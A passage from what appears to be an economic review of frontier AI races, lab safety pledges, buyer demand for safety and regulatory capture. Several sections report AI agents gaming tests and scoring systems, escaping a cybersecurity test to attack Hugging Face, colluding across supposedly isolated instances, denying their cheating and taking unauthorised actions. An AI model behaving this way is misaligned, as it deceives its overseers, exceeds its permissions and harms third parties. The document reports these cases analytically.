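Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that more firms make the race more dangerous, but without assuming a fixed pool of resources. Each new lab brings its own compute. The paper starts from the same 18-month scenario as Gan's work on the compute split inside one lab, and asks when a lab would accept another month of delay. A lab does so only if the delay lowers the total hazard, a measure of the danger accumulated over the period, by at least

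N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers earlier income. κ measures how much a month's head start helps a lab win commercial leadership, and π is that prize's share of what all the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second also grows with N, because a lab with a head start can take the prize from more rivals. For three labs, the total is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%.

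| Labs | Hazard cut a lab requires for a month's delay | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the numbers. Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and the 75% is also an assumption. If a head start were worth half as much, three labs would spend only 8% on research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

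The labs in the table always spend 5% of their compute on safety, so competition changes their speed but not their safety budgets. Gan also tests what happens if every lab must spend 25%. Three racing labs then put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Under a common rule on research, the same safety spending reduces it to about 4%. The racing labs can leave no compute for customers only because the model omits their income from customers during the race, and no company that depends on sales could accept that.

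Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. Developers of current open-weight models share less, since they release the models after a delay and can keep much of the research behind them private.

### When rivals can slow down together

Each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed, whatever they do. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each unit of progress raises a firm's own profit by a and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount b.

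If both firms start level with safety, the outcome depends on h, which measures the danger of racing.

| Danger of racing | Result |
|---|---|
| h is below (1 − g)(a − b) | Both firms keeping pace with safety can't last |
| h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a | The firms may both race or both keep pace with safety |
| h is above (1 − g)a | Keeping pace can last, but a permanent race can't |

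When both firms race, each makes 1 − g more progress per unit of time than if both had kept pace with safety. Each gains only a − b from each unit of that progress, because its rival's progress cancels part of the benefit. If the danger outweighs this gain, both firms are better off keeping pace. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up the full a for each unit of progress it forgoes, so the danger must be greater before it will slow down alone.

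With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms hold back at much lower levels of danger.

If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, stronger rivalry can even make it easier for firms to hold back together. In the example where g is 0.5, raising b from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first limit from 0.5 to 0.25, because the firms gain less by racing together. The second limit stays at 1, so a race is still possible.

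Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm learns about a rival's model only at release, six months after development, the rival can race for six months before anyone responds. At g = 0.5, this secret lead equals three months of development at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the company could shorten the delay by revealing its internal progress.

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has decided to stop, both may race until a disaster occurs. Better information prevents this outcome but gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

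### Where the models disagree

The models give different answers to three questions about competition, and the reasons lie in their assumptions.

| Question | Answers | Assumption that causes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Do more resources increase the danger? | Jensen and colleagues: yes if θ is above α/β. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: yes if there are many firms. | Whether the result depends on how fast safety becomes harder or on how many firms share the market |
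| Does each firm race harder when another joins? | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: yes. Gan: yes in the main case, but not always. | Whether a new firm adds danger or the same total danger is spread over more firms |
| Do rivals slow down when one firm does? | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: yes, if its promise is credible. Gan: only partly. Fudenberg and Koh: it depends on the danger and on what each firm can see. | Whether firms choose a speed once or can keep responding to each other |

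In Gan's main case, the industry's total danger stays the same if a fourth lab joins and all four use the same research share, but each lab then takes a smaller part of that danger into account. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the pressure to race can fall once there are more than three labs. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

In Gan's model, the size of the prize also affects how rivals respond when one lab slows its capability research. If one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each surviving lab would have without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. A lab's only rival therefore always slows, but with five labs, the prize must be more than 15 times that amount for rivals to slow. If one of three labs almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50%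 of compute to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

### Would fewer, larger developers spend more on safety?

These models give some support to the idea that fewer competitors would make the race safer, because a firm with a secure lead can do more safety work and a firm with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry. But that support depends on conditions that a merger or a barrier to entry might not create.

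To feel secure, a leader needs a much longer lead than today's developers seem to have. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days between closed and open-weight models. With the value of κ that Gan uses, a head start of that length gives a leader odds of only about 1.26 to 1 of beating a single follower. Removing ten small developers would do little to make the leader feel secure if one close rival remained.

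A developer with no rivals would still spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. If it bears one fifth of the harm its models cause, being a monopoly doesn't change that share. Gan's common rule has the same limitation, because it maximises the labs' own expected gains and leaves out other people's losses. A monopoly would also weaken what Amodei calls the race to the top, since job candidates and customers who care about safety would have no competing developer to choose.

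A new developer's priorities can matter more than the number of developers. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government-backed project that puts safety before speed could make private firms more careful, even though it adds a competitor. They also find that limiting the number of firms works better in some markets if the remaining firms get more resources.

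Company accounts do not provide a good test of these predictions. Anthropic's estimate that safety used 6% of its research compute covers only one week. Researchers would need figures from several developers over several years to see whether the share falls when a strong rival appears.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks show how they respond to this pressure. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A new version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, without that requirement. It has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the July 8 version.

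When OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches a "High" level of capability before releasing it. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

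OpenAI said it would use this exception only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and judging that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The wording may since have changed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

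OpenAI's exception applies only after a particular event, and the company must publicly explain any use of it. Anthropic instead entirely removed its promise to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators.

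Anthropic argues that a careful developer that pauses alone would lose its influence while others continued. The company warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Investors could add to the pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested in June that analysts might judge the company too slow if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

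Critics reply that a promise to pause is worth little if a company drops it when competition intensifies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's promises could be trusted. Mowshowitz adds that many expected the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

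Gan's results give each side some support. One lab's restraint reduces the risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would, so it helps but is a poor substitute for joint action. However, all labs in Gan's model are equally careful, so it can't be used to test Anthropic's claim that its absence would leave the frontier to less careful developers.

The companies' argument also depends on the assumption that losing the lead would be very damaging. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about competition between states, disputes a similar assumption. It argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and that racing is more dangerous than its supporters believe, so cooperation is in everyone's interest.

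A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can still restrain a developer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep holding back because each knows that if it races, the other will too. For a developer's clause to work this way, rivals would have to know exactly what triggers it and be able to see one another's progress. OpenAI's clause refers to a rival's release, which may come months after the rival began to race.

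Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which shows that it can still slow down without a binding promise. But rivals couldn't predict the delay, so it gave them no reason to slow down in advance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm's caution can influence its competitors when they expect that caution to last.

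## Whether buyers pay for safety

A developer would have less reason to weaken its safety promises if careful work brought in enough extra sales to cover its cost. The largest firms would need few extra sales to do this. Anthropic spent at most about $540 million on safety research compute in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. It spent at most 15 cents per dollar of revenue on computing power to serve paying customers. If it kept the other 85 cents, the research paid for itself as long as about 4% of sales depended on it. This estimate leaves out researchers' pay and any sales lost through wrong refusals or delays.

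A smaller developer needs a much larger share of its sales to depend on a safety project to recover the cost. If a project costs $20 million and both developers have the same margin, Anthropic would break even if 0.14% of its half-year sales depended on the project, while a developer with half-year sales of $100 million would need 24%.

### Safety for the buyer and safety for strangers

Buyers have good reason to pay for a model that does what they ask. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, describes agents that write code to fool the automated tests of their work. A company that pays for working software and gets software that only passes the tests bears the loss itself. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a post on LessWrong, collects more than 3,000 cases of such cheating in real use, with harm ranging from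 minor inconvenience to losses of thousands of dollars. The collection doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't show how often buyers suffer these losses. Buyers also benefit directly from data protection and from models that don't give embarrassing answers.

A filter that stops people from using an AI model to plan a biological attack protects the public. A bank that uses the model to summarise loan documents gains almost nothing from the filter, which may sometimes block its harmless requests. The bank has a reason to pay for the filter only if an attack could also harm the bank, for example through a lawsuit or bad publicity.

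Some safety measures, such as storing customers' conversations to catch criminals who misuse a model, protect other people but make the product worse for the buyer. Safety can therefore raise or lower what a buyer will pay, depending on whom it protects.

### When a developer sells to competing firms

Many AI models reach the public through other companies' products. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking and damage the agency's reputation. In the main version of Tsoy's model, these accidents cost the agencies money but cost the AI provider nothing, so the provider gains from safety only if it can charge more for a safer chatbot.

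Each agency's cost per sale is

cost = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data behind the agency's chatbot, a is the cost with perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents at the model's starting level of safety, where n is 1. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If a is $5, b is $4 and β is 0.5, the cost is $9 at the start, $7 with four times as much data and $6 with 16 times as much.

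The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies add their own safety training and then compete for customers. The provider's training helps every agency, but each data point from the provider is less relevant to an agency than one the agency supplies itself.

Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although its rivals lose them. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β at 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical.

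| Competing firms | Safety data, compared with the amount that maximises joint profit | Compared with the amount best for firms and their customers together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% more | 17% less |
| 5 | 76% more | 5% less |
| 8 | 123% more | 2% more |

The last column leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so it may understate how much safety they need. More competition also doesn't always make products safer. Going from two firms to five reduces the total safety data behind each firm's chatbot by 22%, because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety data.

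The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. If it wins half the gains in each negotiation, then when it spends a dollar on safety training that saves the agencies two dollars, it earns only one dollar in higher fees. With the same split, if the usefulness of its data to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, it gathers only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. That figure assumes agencies pay a lump sum for access. If five agencies pay per token instead, it falls to 18%, because the fee also makes them use the model less.

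While the agencies still do their own training, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the product less safe. Each agency buys enough data to reach the level of safety it wants, so they all pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The provider's choice alone determines how safe the product is only when it does so much that the agencies stop training.

A minimum standard for the provider can therefore raise the industry's total profit. In the example with lump-sum fees, a rule could make the provider quadruple its safety data before joint profit began to fall. The provider would earn less and the agencies would earn more. A standard for the agencies increases safety only if it is above the level they would choose anyway. In Tsoy's model, neither rule lowers total safety, but a very strict one can make agencies stop using the provider's AI model or drive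 the provider out of the market.

If the agencies could switch to another developer or to an open-weight model, they would pay lower fees. In most of the cases Tsoy considers, the same amount of safety training would still be profitable, as long as switching was somewhat difficult. If agencies could switch freely between equivalent models, competition would push fees down until no provider made a profit.

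The main model doesn't directly show whether small firms lose, because all its agencies are identical. In an extension with unequal costs, a firm that sells more invests more, since each reduction in accident costs applies to more sales. With β at 0.5, a firm with twice the sales would choose about 59% more safety data. The model covers only minor harms that become steadily rarer with more training, such as toxic answers and bad advice, and not catastrophes, which no travel agency would pay extra to prevent.

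### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less encouraging result, using a model in which one provider and one application company share the revenue from a product. The provider first makes its AI model safer, and the application company then adds further safety. In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the outcome when the two companies split revenue equally.

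| Minimum safety required | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the application company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The rule in the middle row requires slightly less safety than the market already provided, but it gives the provider a reason to stop contributing. Without the rule, a provider that stopped would have a less safe product and lower revenue. With the rule, the application company must raise the product's safety to 0.49 by itself, and it does so because a tiny profit is better than none. The provider loses little revenue and saves the whole cost of its safety work.

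Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the provider's share is larger. Setting requirements for both companies avoids the problem and can even make both richer, because each can then rely on the other to do its part.

The two models differ mainly in when the companies agree on payment. In the model with the backfiring effect, they fix their shares of revenue before either invests, so the provider keeps half even if it leaves all the safety work to its partner. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and bargains afterwards. A customer that has to do more of the safety training itself gains less from the AI model and will only agree to a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of the work it skipped.

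The effect of a weak safety rule also depends on how costs rise. When each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, the application company only partly makes up for a provider that does too little, which leaves a shortfall that a weak rule can reduce. In Tsoy's model, each extra data point costs the same, so firms make up the whole shortfall without a rule.

Tsoy's timing better fits the usual arrangement, in which a developer sells access to a finished model at a price it can change. The other model better fits a long partnership with a fixed revenue share, where a weak law on hiring tools or chatbots could help the provider at its partner's expense. In the example, the rule raises the provider's profit by 31% and cuts the application company's by 97%. Application companies are often much smaller than the developers that supply them, so this is another way a safety rule can favour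 a large firm, even if no company leaves the market.

### What buyers pay for

Experiments show that consumers will pay for their own privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose between AI assistants whose prices and features varied at random. The researchers compared how much each feature affected people's choices with how much a one-dollar price difference did.

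| Feature to avoid | Value of avoiding it, per month |
|---|---|
| People reviewing conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| Use of conversations for training | $2.97 |

Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices, so a private but expensive assistant would still lose many customers. The largest figure in the table is what consumers would pay to avoid human review, but such review helps developers catch people who misuse a model. A developer could reduce this conflict by telling users how rarely human review happens.

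*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports a real-money experiment in which 610 people used a simulated online shop with optional AI personalisation, then said how much they would pay for a label showing whether future AI systems had data security problems. The researchers contrast their results with earlier work that found little willingness to pay for privacy, and suggest that verified disclosure need not put a company at a disadvantage. This experiment and the earlier work both concern the buyer's own data, so neither shows that people would pay to protect strangers.

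Evidence about business buyers is weaker. In a survey by G2, a website that reviews business software, efficiency was the main reason buyers gave for paying more for AI, at 84%. G2 presents the survey to software sellers as a guide to what they can charge for, so it may miss reasons that sellers find less useful. Buyers may also require safety before considering a product at all, which wouldn't appear in answers about paying extra.

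Buyers' guides suggest that willingness to pay for safety depends on the task. AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026) recommends choosing by price for simple, high-volume work such as sorting documents, where small and open-weight models can be enough. Errors in such work are usually easy to fix. An agent that can delete files or send payments can do more damage, so buyers have more reason to pay for one that stays within its limits.

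Laws can create demand for safety information that buyers wouldn't seek on their own. For example, a company whose hiring tool must pass a bias audit needs information about the model the tool uses. But the EU AI Act already requires providers of closed general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, and a developer can't charge much extra for documents that its rivals also have to supply. A purchasing rule would reward careful developers more if it set a standard that some of their rivals failed.

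A government can also use its buying power against safety restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its contract dispute with Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance protects people other than the customer, so the Pentagon had little reason to pay for it.

Safety incidents are another test of demand for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scoring system. If buyers punished such failures heavily, Anthropic should have gained customers that quarter. Its revenue kept growing, but more slowly than before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly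 to a strong new OpenAI model.

This is weak evidence, because many other things affected sales in the same months. The breach also harmed another company, not OpenAI's customers, who might have cared more if the agents had deleted their files. A proper test would compare OpenAI's monthly customer losses with its rivals', before and after the incident.

### Whether buyers can tell which models are safe

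A developer can charge more for a safer model only if buyers can tell that it is safer. If they can't, they will pay the same for it as for a less safe one, and the careful developer will earn less. A large buyer can test models on its own work before signing a contract, but a small one usually has to rely on published results.

Most public data on model safety come from developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security and safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which provides an outside measure. The tracker has 17 sets of tests, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. One set uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

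OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Suppose a company's agents have 100 similar opportunities to cheat a month and each instance of cheating costs $200 to repair. The expected monthly damage is $160 with Astra, $820 with Opus 5.5 and $10,180 with Grok 4.7. If the models are otherwise equal, that company should be willing to pay up to $9,360 a month more for Opus 5.5 than for Grok 4.7.

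The test is less useful for choosing between the best models. Given the margin of error, Opus 5.5's cheating rate could be between 1.2% and 7.8%, which puts the expected damage between $240 and $1,560. A buyer can be confident that Opus 5.5 is better than Grok 4.7, but can't say precisely how much it would gain by switching to Astra. A developer that halved an already low cheating rate might therefore struggle to prove it to customers.

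The ranking also changes with the test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, all five frontier models cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents from the two developers with the lowest cheating rates took unauthorised actions online in a British evaluation. A lower failure rate is a reason to prefer one model to another, but the model still needs supervision.

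Gray Swan also publishes results that matter mainly to people other than the buyer. A single attempt to get past the safeguards against biological misuse succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The more resistant model is better for the public, but even with better information, the bank with its loan documents has no reason to pay for the difference, because the benefit goes to others.

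Ratings must be independent and fast to be useful. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising compute costs are making it harder for outside researchers to evaluate new models. A rating published after most customers have chosen a model will have little effect on sales.

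### Safety ratings, size and sales

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, rates companies instead of models. For its July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts used 37 indicators to grade nine developers on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table compares the index scores of four of the developers with their cheating rates from Gray Swan.

| Developer | Safety index score | Cheating rates of some of its models |
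|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

At first sight, safety and commercial success go together. The three clearest incumbents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the highest index scores. OpenAI and Anthropic, which take the top two places, earn far more from AI than China's leading firms, and their models took the first seven places in the cheating test. Two much smaller developers, DeepSeek and Mistral, came last in the index, with 0.47 and 0.33.

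But wealth alone doesn't produce a good score. Meta scored 1.32. Alibaba's cloud company scored 0.87, almost the same as the far smaller Z.ai, at 0.88. xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, did worse than all three. Company size doesn't explain the cheating rates either, because they vary too much between models from the same company. Google's worst model cheated almost eight times as often as its best. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, so a model's generation may matter more than its maker's budget.

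The four open-weight models that Gray Swan tested did poorly, cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the makers of open-weight models near the bottom. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world and Z.ai is a much smaller developer, so these results also don't correspond closely to company size.

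Where safety and sales go together, it is hard to say why. Customers may choose OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents are reliable. High revenue may pay for more safety work, or skilled researchers may make a model both more capable and less likely to cheat. With so few developers, comparing scores and sales can't separate these explanations. It would help to follow one developer's sales after its score changed, while its prices and its models' abilities stayed about the same.

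The index also partly measures what a company publishes. Its indicators include safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies and public reporting, and its first recommendation to DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai is to publish a full safety framework. A small developer with a well-behaved model could get a low grade because it has written little about its safety work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. If buyers treat the scores as certification, they will favour developers that can easily afford the staff to write policies and answer questionnaires.

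Documents can also make large developers look safer than they are. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to what companies do. It gave OpenAI the best marks for risk assessment, based on evidence collected up to June 3. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety test. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first overall even though the reviewers criticised it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

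The institute's stated aim is to use reputational pressure to offset companies' commercial reasons to neglect safety. That pressure is strongest on well-known developers. Direct tests of models could help a new developer more, because they measure how its model behaves and don't require it to have a large policy department. Gray Swan pays for its public tests, so a new developer with a reliable model could get free evidence to show customers.

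## Whether large developers seek safety rules to shut out rivals

A developer that can't charge buyers more for safety work may still gain from it if a law makes rivals do the same work at greater cost. Critics say this is why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for safety rules. Supporting that accusation requires separate evidence about what the companies want and what the rules would do.

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's alliance

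The economist George Stigler set out the standard version of this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit and give politicians votes and campaign money in return. A few firms can prevail over a much larger public because each firm has far more at stake. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to five firms. Each firm gains $20 million a year and will hire lobbyists to keep it, while each consumer loses only $1, too little to justify the time needed to read the bill.

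Stigler listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, control over new entrants, restraints on substitute products and fixed prices. His examples included the US airline regulator, which had not approved a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. In AI, requiring a licence for frontier models would control entry, and limits on open-weight models would restrain a substitute. An agreement among developers to slow down could work somewhat like fixed prices, because firms could keep their customers without improving their products as fast.

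Many people who want safety rules don't stand to profit from them. The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how such people can end up on the same side as firms that do. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported it on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, so the bootleggers hardly had to argue for it.

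In Yandle's account, campaigners and the firms that profit from the same rule don't need to cooperate or deceive anyone. The firms may therefore be acting out of self-interest even when the campaigners are sincere, and the campaigners may still be right. AI is unusual because the head of a leading company makes much of the moral argument himself.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the proposal describes preemption, the replacement of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the new system would need.

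Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators, and disclose results and incidents. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Another proposal would give developers a channel for reporting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. This would protect the public if the copy lacked safeguards, but it would also protect leading developers from low-cost imitation.

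In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, citing AI's growing role in building its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he wanted governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

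*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival companies agreed with the essay within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that on September 21 OpenAI called for US-led international technical standards.

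Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed the work (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's reported name and identifies its model as FINRA, the private organization that regulates American brokers.

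The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight and hope to launch their standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

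In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, Semafor, 2026).

In November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI and control the overall pace of frontier AI development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was received coolly outside Anthropic.

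### What the critics say

David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, responded to the September essay by daring Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also thinks people exaggerate the danger, and told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

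A month later, Sacks objected more specifically to a draft bill he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. The draft would treat models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as frontier models. Sacks granted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

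The R Street Institute calls the companies' support for regulation "rational business strategy rather than conspiracy", because a firm that expects rules has good reason to favour those it can already meet. It compares the companies to large cryptocurrency exchanges, which built extensive compliance systems and then campaigned for federal licences that would require such systems. A second R Street article, *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, says that "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats" result when legislators who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate.

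Aidan Gomez leads Cohere, a Canadian developer much smaller than OpenAI. Mills counts him among the critics of the industry's safety campaign. Gomez told the Guardian in 2023 that long-term threats deserved study but could distract politicians from the harm AI was already doing. A law written around catastrophic risk would also put more weight on the safety work that frontier developers know best.

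Makers of open-weight models have a practical objection to safety rules that would require developers to monitor every use. They never see the requests that users run on their own machines, so they could not comply, while a closed developer could do so with a small share of its computing power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023 of trying to capture regulation of the industry, and warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI.

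The dispute has since grown with the market for Chinese open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American developers are warning of risk just as these cheaper models reduce their commercial lead. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed each other on China and open-source AI throughout the year.

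These critics have interests too. Nvidia earns more when more developers buy chips, Cohere competes with the companies that would run the standards body, and Sacks has spent much of his career investing in start-ups. Their arguments may still be right, but their motives are no easier to verify than Amodei's.

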